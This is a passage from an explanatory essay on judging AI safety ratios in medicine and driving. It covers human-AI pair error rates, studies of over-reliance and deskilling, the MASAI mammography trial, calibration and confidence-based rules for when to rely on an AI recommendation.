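Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin could eventually provide better evidence, but its hours are limited. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla recently moved the service's closing time from 10 pm to 11 pm, and that Elon Musk said the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. Closing at 11 avoids some of the most dangerous driving, so comparing the service with people who drive at all hours would overstate its safety, even if Tesla published how many miles its robotaxis drive.

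## When the AI advises and a person decides

Waymo's ratios describe software that acts alone. Much medical AI only advises a doctor or nurse, whose decisions can lower the safety ratio. In the invented scan-reader example, the ratio fell from 10 to 2. How far it falls depends on how often the person catches wrong advice and how often they override correct advice.

### The error rate of the pair

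Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Let *e* be the AI system's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong advice that the person catches, and *w* the share of its correct advice that she wrongly overrides. The AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and she accepts a fraction 1 − *c* of that wrong advice, which produces *e*(1 − *c*) errors per case. The AI is right in the other 1 − *e* of cases, and she overrides a fraction *w* of those, which produces (1 − *e*)*w*. The pair's error rate is the sum:

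*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong in 10% of cases and a program is wrong in 1%, so the program's safety ratio is 10. When the doctor decides with the program's advice, she catches 30% of its errors and overrides 3% of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, she accepts 70 of the program's 100 errors and overrides 297 of its 9,900 correct answers. Together they are wrong in 367 cases, or 3.7%, so the safety ratio falls from 10 to 2.7.

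A conscientious doctor could easily produce numbers like these if she followed the program in seven cases out of ten and used her own judgement in the other three, whatever the program advised. If her own judgement is wrong 10% of the time, she overrides 3% of the correct advice (0.3 × 0.1) and catches 27% of the wrong advice (0.3 × 0.9). The pair's error rate is again 3.7%.

About four-fifths of the pair's errors come from overriding correct advice, and a better program doesn't prevent those errors. In the table, *c* stays at 30% and *w* at 3%, and only the program changes.

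| AI system's error rate | Safety ratio of the AI alone | Error rate of the pair | Safety ratio of the pair | Largest *w* at which the doctor improves on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9.7% | 1.03 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.4% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 3.7% | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.1% | 3.3 | 0.03% |

Improving the program's ratio from 10 to 100 raises the pair's ratio only from 2.7 to 3.3. Even a perfect program would leave it at 3.3, because the doctor would still override 3% of its answers.

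The last column comes from comparing the errors she removes, *ec*, with the errors she adds, (1 − *e*)*w*. If the program is wrong in 1% of cases, she has to be more than 99 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice for patients to do better than with the program alone. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, she has to be more than 9 times as likely. The doctor in the example is 10 times as likely, so she slightly improves on the results of a program that is no better than she is, but worsens the results of a much better one.

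The formula treats all errors as equal, so it may undervalue her involvement. If her overrides mostly mean ordering an extra test, and the wrong advice she catches would have sent someone home with a heart attack, her involvement could justify many harmless mistakes. The formula also overstates her contribution when there are more than two possible answers, because she can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

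### How often people catch wrong advice

Researchers often measure reliance by asking for a decision, showing the AI's advice and then asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it as over-reliance when someone abandons a correct answer for wrong advice, and as under-reliance when someone keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice. This method can't measure reliance when the person's first answer agrees with the AI's. But a patient is still harmed when the doctor and the program both miss a tumour, so *c* has to count those cases as uncaught.

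*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment at Ohio State University that tested people's response to good and bad advice separately. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and other cases low.

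When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Participants shown misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The algorithm's errors should have been easy to catch, because it had done poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the annotations had little influence, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction.

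These percentages describe ratings of concern, so they can't go into the pair formula as values of *c* and *w*. They also describe the extremes of the AI's performance, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a real system would mislead its nurses. Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people from being misled. The experiment does show that a person's skill without AI is a poor guide to the errors she will catch with it. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the team therefore proposes that evaluations must at least test people and AI together and include cases in which the AI does badly.

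A second reason for a low *c* is that people and AI often get the same cases wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was wrong on 31% of the questions in the main comparison. People working without it were right about half the time overall, but only about 29% of the time on the questions it got wrong. Even if they had ignored the model's advice, they would have corrected fewer than a third of its errors.

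Xu's team also tested how much the model helped people on questions where it was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the benefit came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Specialists might do better in their own field than these participants did on a mix of difficult questions.

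### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which made its results less dependent on any one unusual task or badly designed screen. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scores, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

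The human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). An AI system that passes a tenfold test is by definition better than people, so it belongs to the second case.

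Two tasks from one of the experiments show how misleading the AI's own ratio can be. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and the participants came from the same pool.

| Errors per 100 cases | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Safety ratio of the AI | Safety ratio of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 45 | 27 | 31 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Identifying birds | 19 | 27 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

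The AI was worse than people at identifying birds, yet its advice nearly halved their errors. It was much better than people at spotting fake reviews, but reduced their errors by less than a third. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, a hospital that rejected every program with a ratio below ten could miss one that would have greatly helped its specialists.

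The comparison is slightly unfair to human-AI pairs, because the baseline is whichever partner scored higher, and luck contributes to high scores. But luck is unlikely to explain an effect as large as −0.54. A more serious limitation is that results varied widely between experiments, so we can't predict from the average how any particular clinic will do. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the research offers little evidence about arrangements that give each partner the part of the work it does best.

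Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Pairs tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and when the AI explained itself, which had made no detectable difference in the earlier review. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the findings about explanations and divided work need confirmation.

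### Minimum accuracy for different users

If the same program produces different results with different users, a hospital might set a different accuracy requirement for each group of users. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) tries to do this with a computer simulation. The main version multiplies the AI's error rate by reliance, the chance that a nurse follows the advice. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a nurse follows its advice 94% of the time, the predicted error rate is 9.4%. In the model, reliance rises with task difficulty and falls with the nurse's experience.

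| User and task | AI accuracy needed for under 10% errors | AI accuracy needed for under 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, hard task | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| No experience, easy task | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years' experience, hard task | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Ten years' experience, easy task | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to nine data points from earlier experiments, in which 3,502 people recruited online used an AI to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. No nurses took part in the study. The effects of experience and difficulty are assumptions based on theory and other studies. Tajima therefore presents the thresholds as illustrations and says their order matters more than the exact percentages.

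Even the order is doubtful, because the main version assumes that nurses are always right when they override the AI, which sets *w* to zero in the pair formula. Tajima also tried a version without this assumption. If a nurse follows the advice with probability *R*, the AI's accuracy is *A* and her own is *p*, the error rate is *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*). A perfect AI removes only the first term, so the nurse's own errors remain. In this model, experienced nurses on easy tasks follow a perfect AI only 57% of the time. If they are right in 80% of cases by themselves, the error rate cannot fall below 8.6%. If they are right in 70% or fewer, no AI could bring it below 10%.

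This version can reverse the table's ranking. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and nurses are right 80% of the time without it. On a hard task, inexperienced nurses follow the advice 94% of the time, and the error rate is 10.6%. On an easy task, experienced nurses follow it 54% of the time, and the error rate is 14.6%. Real nurses would probably be more accurate on the easy task, which could reverse the order again. A hospital therefore has to measure its own staff's accuracy before it can say which group needs the better program.

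### A trial of the whole arrangement

Clinical trials can avoid estimating *c* and *w* by counting what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on the mammogram's estimated risk, and marked suspicious areas for them.

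The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers at screening, and others have grown since. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that interval cancers are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers.

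MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it only had to rule out that the AI-supported method was more than 20% worse than the old one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because the whole interval was below 1.20.

As a safety ratio, the result is 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.54, which is far below ten. The control group had 93 interval cancers and the AI group had 82, whereas a tenfold reduction would have left about 9. The non-inferiority result was also fairly close. With two or three more interval cancers in the AI group, the confidence interval for its rate relative to the control group's would probably have crossed the 1.20 limit, and the trial would have been inconclusive.

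Other results were more favourable. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same at 98.5%. Screening without AI therefore missed 1.34 times as many cancers (26.2 per 100, compared with 19.5). The published figures imply that the AI group had about 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years, so the higher detection rate may overstate the benefit to patients.

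A margin of 20% is reasonable here, even for a test that looks for cancer, because the new method also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% in a specialty with too few doctors. The margin is still a judgement, and accepting it repeatedly could be dangerous. If a clinic replaced its method four times, and each new method had a 20% higher rate of interval cancers than the last, the final rate would be about twice the original. Comparing every new method with the original would prevent this.

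The MASAI trial tested a particular program together with the radiologists who used it and one way of dividing the reading, so its result doesn't show how often the program would err without radiologists. A clinic that wanted to let the program dismiss low-risk mammograms by itself would need a new trial.

### Whether better systems make people less careful

Research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* suggests that people tend to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails, which researchers call complacency. In one experiment the paper cites, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, although they still noticed fewer than people doing the task by hand. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours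 tend to underestimate the chance of an error. The paper also cites studies which found that people cannot stay effectively attentive for hours while waiting for something rare.

Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information more when it is valuable and less when it is hard to obtain. Suppose a doctor spends two minutes checking each recommendation. If 5% of them are wrong, she finds an error every 40 minutes on average. If 0.5% are wrong, finding one takes nearly seven hours, which she could have spent seeing other patients.

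Complacency would have to be extreme to cancel out a large improvement in the system. The rate of accepted wrong advice is *e*(1 − *c*), where *e* is the AI's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the person catches. If *e* falls by a factor of ten, the rate of accepted wrong advice rises only if 1 − *c* grows more than tenfold. Since 1 − *c* cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if the person was catching more than 90% of the errors before. For example, a doctor who catches 60% of a program's 500 errors lets 200 through. If a better program makes only 50 errors, then 50 get through even if she stops checking.

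The exception is when supervisors are highly effective. In the earlier invented example of supervised Teslas, the software alone would have had 20 crashes, but attentive drivers prevented 18, leaving 2. If the software became ten times safer and the drivers stopped paying attention, there would still be 2 crashes. If the drivers had been preventing 19 of the 20, the same changes would have doubled the number of crashes from 1 to 2.

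More trust can also reduce errors, because people who trust a good program override less of its correct advice. If the doctor with the 1% program accepted all its advice, the pair's error rate would fall from 3.7% to 1%. But she would then provide no protection if the program got worse. If a faulty update or a new scanner raised the program's error rate to 20%, the pair's error rate would also be 20%. If she still caught 30% of the wrong advice and overrode 3% of the correct advice, it would be 16.4%. That is only slightly better, though she might also notice that something had changed.

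A reliable aid does not always make people complacent. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect it to be flawless and react strongly when it errs. In the experiments Tajima used, reliance rose by only about 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in accuracy. However, those participants had not used the system for long, and complacency may develop only after longer use, such as in a clinic where the program has been right for months.

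### Loss of skill

Using an AI system for a long time could also weaken the skills people need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and a program can mark possible ones on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the program after it had become available.

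*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, which compared colonoscopies done without AI assistance, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years in practice. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suggested over-reliance on AI as a partial cause.

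The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The later group included fewer women and more sedated patients. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain. The later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI also may not have been chosen at random. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were about equally common in both periods.

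The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it points to a real change in behaviour. But the doctors averaged only 76 colonoscopies each across both periods, which, as Zhou points out, is too few to analyse them individually. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change in habits is at least as plausible an explanation, and Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI assistance.

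Patients may still benefit overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when doctors use it and lowers it by 6 when they don't, a clinic will find adenomas in more patients overall once it uses AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies. These figures come from different groups of patients, so the 43% is only rough, and the benefit is uncertain. Zhou's hospital tried a program for three months, saw no improvement and stopped.

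A drop in unaided performance would also inflate the safety ratio. Suppose that 40 patients in 100 have an adenoma. Doctors who find adenomas in 28.4 of these patients miss 11.6, and doctors who find them in 22.4 miss 17.6. A program that misses 4 would have a ratio of 2.9 against the first group and 4.4 against the second, though the program is the same. Budzyń's team suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. Zhou considers this hard to establish without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. A hospital that measures its doctors' performance before the program arrives can detect a decline by continuing to schedule some procedures without it.

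## Deciding when to rely on a single recommendation

A safety ratio describes thousands of cases, but a doctor who receives a program's recommendation has to decide about one patient. In the earlier example, the doctor is wrong in 10% of cases and the program in 1%. Suppose 95% of cases are easy for the program, and it errs in 0.2% of those and 16.2% of the rest. The doctor errs in 10% of each kind.

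| In 10,000 cases | Easy (9,500) | Hard (500) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's errors | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Program's errors | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Program's safety ratio | 50 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Errors if the doctor takes the hard cases | 19 | 50 | 69 |

The program is ten times safer than the doctor on average. It is fifty times safer on easy cases but more dangerous on hard ones. If the hospital sends the hard cases to the doctor, who then reads only one case in 20, the total error rate falls to about 0.7% and the ratio rises from 10 to 14.5, even though the program has not improved.

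A doctor who disagrees with the program can use the same figures. If there are only two possible answers and the doctor's errors are independent of the program's, the program is right in 98% of their disagreements about easy cases, and the doctor is right in about 64% of their disagreements about hard ones.

### The expected-loss rule

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong in this case, *q* the chance that the person would be wrong, *L* the loss from an error and *r* the cost of a review, such as the doctor's time. Following the AI costs *pL* on average, and asking the person costs *qL* + *r*. It is therefore better to rely on the AI when

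*pL* < *qL* + *r*, or equivalently *p* < *q* + *r*/*L*.

In the hard cases, *p* is 16.2% and *q* is 10%, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 6.2% of the loss from an error. If the loss from an error equals the cost of 50 reviews, *r*/*L* is 2% and the doctor should take the case. If the loss equals the cost of only ten reviews, *r*/*L* is 10% and the hospital should accept the program's answer, even though the doctor is more accurate.

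The rule doesn't use the overall safety ratio, so it can still be right to rely on a program that is worse than the doctor on average where its *p* is low. *q* should be the person's error rate under the conditions in which she will actually decide. If she sees the AI's advice first, that rate may differ from her unaided rate, as it did for the nursing students who saw misleading predictions.

### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

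The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the doctor misses 10% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. The table gives losses in units of one false alarm and leaves out the resources used for review.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer, according to the program | 3% | 60% |
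| Program's advice | No cancer | Cancer |
| Equal costs: loss from following the program | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Equal costs: loss if the doctor decides | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unequal costs: loss from following the program | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Unequal costs: loss if the doctor decides | 0.16 | 1.24 |

If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, the hospital should follow the program for patient A and ask the doctor about patient B. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad, both decisions reverse. The program's advice for patient A has a 3% chance of missing a cancer, so the expected loss from following it is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. The doctor's expected loss for the same patient is 0.03 × 0.1 × 20 for a missed cancer plus 0.97 × 0.1 for a false alarm, or about 0.16.

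### Probabilities that match outcomes

The rule needs a value of *p* for each case. A program's stated confidence can serve as *p* only if the program is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. Researchers test this by grouping past cases by stated confidence and checking how often the program was right in each group. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a paper on diagnosing ear infections, recommends such checks for any model that gives probabilities. They matter because modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, according to 2017 research by Guo and colleagues cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026).

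Even a modest test can be useful to a hospital. If the program makes 81 errors in 500 hard cases, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 13% to 20%. The whole interval is above the doctor's 10% error rate, so the hospital has good evidence for leaving those cases to her.

Calibration alone is not enough. A program that claimed to be 99% sure every time would be perfectly calibrated in the example, since it is wrong in 1% of cases, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which cases to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) calls the missing property metacognitive sensitivity and measures it by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This chance is 0.5 for the program that always claims 99% and about 0.88 for one that only labels cases as easy or hard. Developers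 can often correct poor calibration afterwards by converting the scores, but improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model.

Li and Steyvers also calculate how much sensitivity improves decisions. In their model, a person follows the AI only when its confidence is above the point where its chance of being right equals her own. For the doctor who errs in 10% of cases and the program that errs in 1%, their formula gives a combined error rate of 0.35% if the program's sensitivity is 0.99. The doctor would decide fewer than 2% of the cases. With a program that makes half as many errors but whose confidence is uninformative, the combined error rate would be 0.5%. The program with a ratio of 10 would therefore lead to better decisions than one with a ratio of 20. The 0.35% figure is a best case, because the model assumes that the doctor knows her own accuracy and applies the rule perfectly.

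### Abstention and unfamiliar cases

A program can also apply the rule itself by abstaining, or passing a case to a person without giving an answer. *ClinNet* (2026) describes a program that grades knee arthritis and attaches an uncertainty score to each grade. The scores were significantly higher for the scans it misgraded, so ambiguous scans can go to a specialist. But this difference is an average, so a hospital would still need to know how many wrong grades come with low uncertainty.

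Abstaining can easily inflate a program's safety ratio. If the program in the example abstained on every hard case, its ratio on the remaining cases would be 50. A developer who publishes that figure should also publish how often the program abstains.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the cutoff so that the chance of missing a danger stays within a chosen limit. Suppose a warning system has given risk scores to 99 past situations that proved dangerous, and its designers set the alarm cutoff at the fifth-lowest score. If the next dangerous situation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so the chance that it falls below the cutoff and triggers no alarm is 5%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) tested the method on a system that alerts drivers. Worse risk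 scores led to more false alarms but did not increase the share of dangers missed.

That guarantee is also an average, so a program can meet a 99% guarantee even if it is right in only 83.8% of the hard cases.

Confidence scores may also fail to identify a case unlike anything in the training data. A program with two possible answers has to divide 100% between them, even if someone gives it a scan of the wrong organ. Developers therefore need a separate check that compares each new case with the training data. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told participants that a heart-sound program had learned from people no older than 21. An age check would stop such a program from advising on a 70-year-old.

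### The safety-aware ROC method

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, have developed the safety-aware ROC, a way to turn a clinic's safety requirements into rules about when to rely on a program (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*). An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the tradeoff between a test's missed cases and its false alarms as the cutoff moves.

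Clinicians first choose two targets. They might require that at least 95% of the patients the program flags have the disease, and that at least 99% of those it clears do not. The method then searches past local cases for the cutoffs that meet these targets. Cases above the upper cutoff fall in a "rule-in" zone and cases below the lower one fall in a "rule-out" zone, and the program may act alone in both. Cases between the cutoffs fall in a gray zone, where a person must review them. Stricter targets enlarge the gray zone, so people have more cases to review.

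Kim's team compared two FDA-cleared mammography programs on 1,000 past cases. The first program did better on the usual measure, the chance that a cancer gets a higher score than a healthy case (0.928 against 0.882). It also left fewer cases in the gray zone when the targets were below 95%. But when the rule-out zone was required to contain no cancers, the second program ruled out 290 cases and the first only 167. Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* concludes that accuracy measures alone can mislead.

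The strictest result is also the least certain. By the rule of three, finding no cancers in 290 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. The cutoff also depends on the lowest-scoring cancer in the data, so one unusual tumour could change it a lot. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cutoffs this strict may be unstable and the zones depend on how common the disease is.

Less strict targets have a different problem, because each one applies to a zone as a whole. Suppose the program clears 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have very low scores and a 0.2% chance of cancer, and 100 have scores near the cutoff and an 8% chance. About 10 of the 1,000 have cancer, so the zone meets a 99% target, but a doctor who relied on the program for a patient near the cutoff would have an 8% chance of missing a cancer.

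Sending a case to a person also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Radiologists struggled with the gray-zone cases too. They were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they often flagged healthy patients. That supports letting the program clear those cases on its own, but it means a hospital has to measure *q* separately for each zone.

### Whether showing confidence helps

An early experiment found that people use confidence scores sensibly but may not benefit from them. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to judge from a short profile whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Participants gave an answer, received help from an AI model and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Without confidence scores, they chose the model's answer about equally often regardless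 of its confidence. With the scores, they chose it more often when the model's confidence was above 80%.

Their trust was better calibrated, but their final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. Under the expected-loss rule, they should always have followed it, so knowing when its confidence was low could not help them. Doctors can have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners who wrongly changed their decisions on the AI's advice tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessments were often unstable in those cases.

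Li and Steyvers tested a situation where people had more to contribute. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. Each then saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could revise their own.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | Participants' accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
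| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, with a safety ratio just below 1, but it still cut their errors from 43 to 22 per 100. The AI in the first row was more accurate, but people using it still made 33 errors per 100 because its confidence scores were uninformative. These results may not carry over to practice, since a sensitivity of 0.99 is nearly perfect. Participants also saw the correct answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could learn what the scores meant, whereas a radiologist may wait months to find out whether she was right.

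Language models often express confidence in words. Li and Steyvers cite 2025 research by Steyvers and others in which people were better at identifying correct answers when a model's wording conveyed its confidence well. But overconfident wording can lead people to rely on a model too much, as the title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) indicates. Linking to sources only partly solves this problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when the sources offer weak support.

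People may also be misled by a stated risk that they doubt. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed invented breast-imaging cases. They chose the right management in 84% of cases when the model's risk estimate matched the case and 67% when it did not, although they had much less confidence in the mismatched estimates. Advanced residents were barely affected, but the published figures imply that accuracy among early-stage residents fell from about 77% to 45%.

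Advice can also distort people's confidence in themselves, which they need to judge *q*. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* found that AI support made dental professionals more confident even when they were wrong.

### Separating correct reliance from agreement

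Counting how often people agree with an AI does not reveal whether they rely on it well, because they may have reached the same answer anyway. Two better measures use only the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, when she was wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which she keeps her own answer, when she was right and the AI was wrong.

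Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, applied both measures to 223 dermatologists, who each judged 24 skin lesions. The AI was right about 19 of them. In 67% of cases, the dermatologist's final answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. This is little evidence of heavy reliance, because in 94% of those cases the dermatologist's first answer had already matched the advice in the same way.

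The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of the cases where switching would have helped (relative AI reliance), and kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where switching would have done harm (relative self-reliance), for a total of 96%. Someone who switched at random in 10% of disagreements would score 10% and 90%, so only a total above 100% shows an ability to tell correct advice from wrong. The confidence displayed with the advice could not help the dermatologists, because the researchers had set it at random. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have given 79%.

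The dermatologists caught only 44% of the AI's wrong advice if we also count the cases in which they started with the same wrong answer. This is the figure to use in the pair-error formula.

Measuring responses to correct and wrong advice separately also shows when an apparent improvement is just more agreement with the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But there was no sign that they helped participants recognize errors, since participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led people to accept more correct advice but also to abandon more of their own correct answers.

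Residents in a children's emergency department diagnosed fractures more accurately with help from an AI. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that, after seeing the AI's advice, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. They had initially been wrong about roughly one patient in eight, so the AI helped them correct about a third of their errors.

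### When conditions change

The main objection to relying on case-level confidence is that the scores can become wrong without warning. Suppose the hospital in the first example buys a new scanner. It produces 500 of the 9,500 scans that the program labels easy, and the program misreads 20% of those 500. None of the resulting 100 errors reaches the doctor, because the program's confidence scores are as high as before. Total errors rise from 69 to 168, and the safety ratio of the program and doctor together falls from 14.5 to 6.

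A change in patients can have the same effect. Suppose a program is calibrated in a clinic where 10% of patients have a disease, and it estimates one patient's risk at 5%. If a patient with the same scan comes from a group in which 30% have the disease, the true risk is about 17%.

Doctors may not notice such a change. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only six reported noticing a decline without a specific prompt. Those who had to give their own answer first did no better overall, and they lost confidence in themselves even though their unaided accuracy held steady. The study shows how poorly people detect a failing system, but it used sharp drops in accuracy and no confidence scores, so it doesn't show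 how a program's scores behave.

This objection applies at least as strongly to a tenfold average, which also comes from past conditions. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep checking the cases they would otherwise leave to the program. In the scanner example, a random sample of 500 "easy" cases should contain about 1 error if nothing has changed and about 6 after the new scanner arrives. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds four or more errors, it has an 87% chance of detecting the problem and a 2% chance of a false alarm. But the checks need a better reference standard than the doctor's opinion, because she is wrong about 10% of easy cases and her mistakes would produce about 50 apparent errors in the sample.

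## What waiting for ten costs, and what regulators ask for instead

A tenfold threshold keeps cars that are two or three times safer than human drivers out of general use, and people die in crashes that those cars would have avoided. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and that automated cars could take over a tenth of all driving, which accounts for 4,000 of the deaths. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would save 2,000 lives a year, and cars ten times as safe would save 3,600. If the twice-as-safe cars were ready now but the country waited three years for the safer ones, 6,000 more people would die during the wait.

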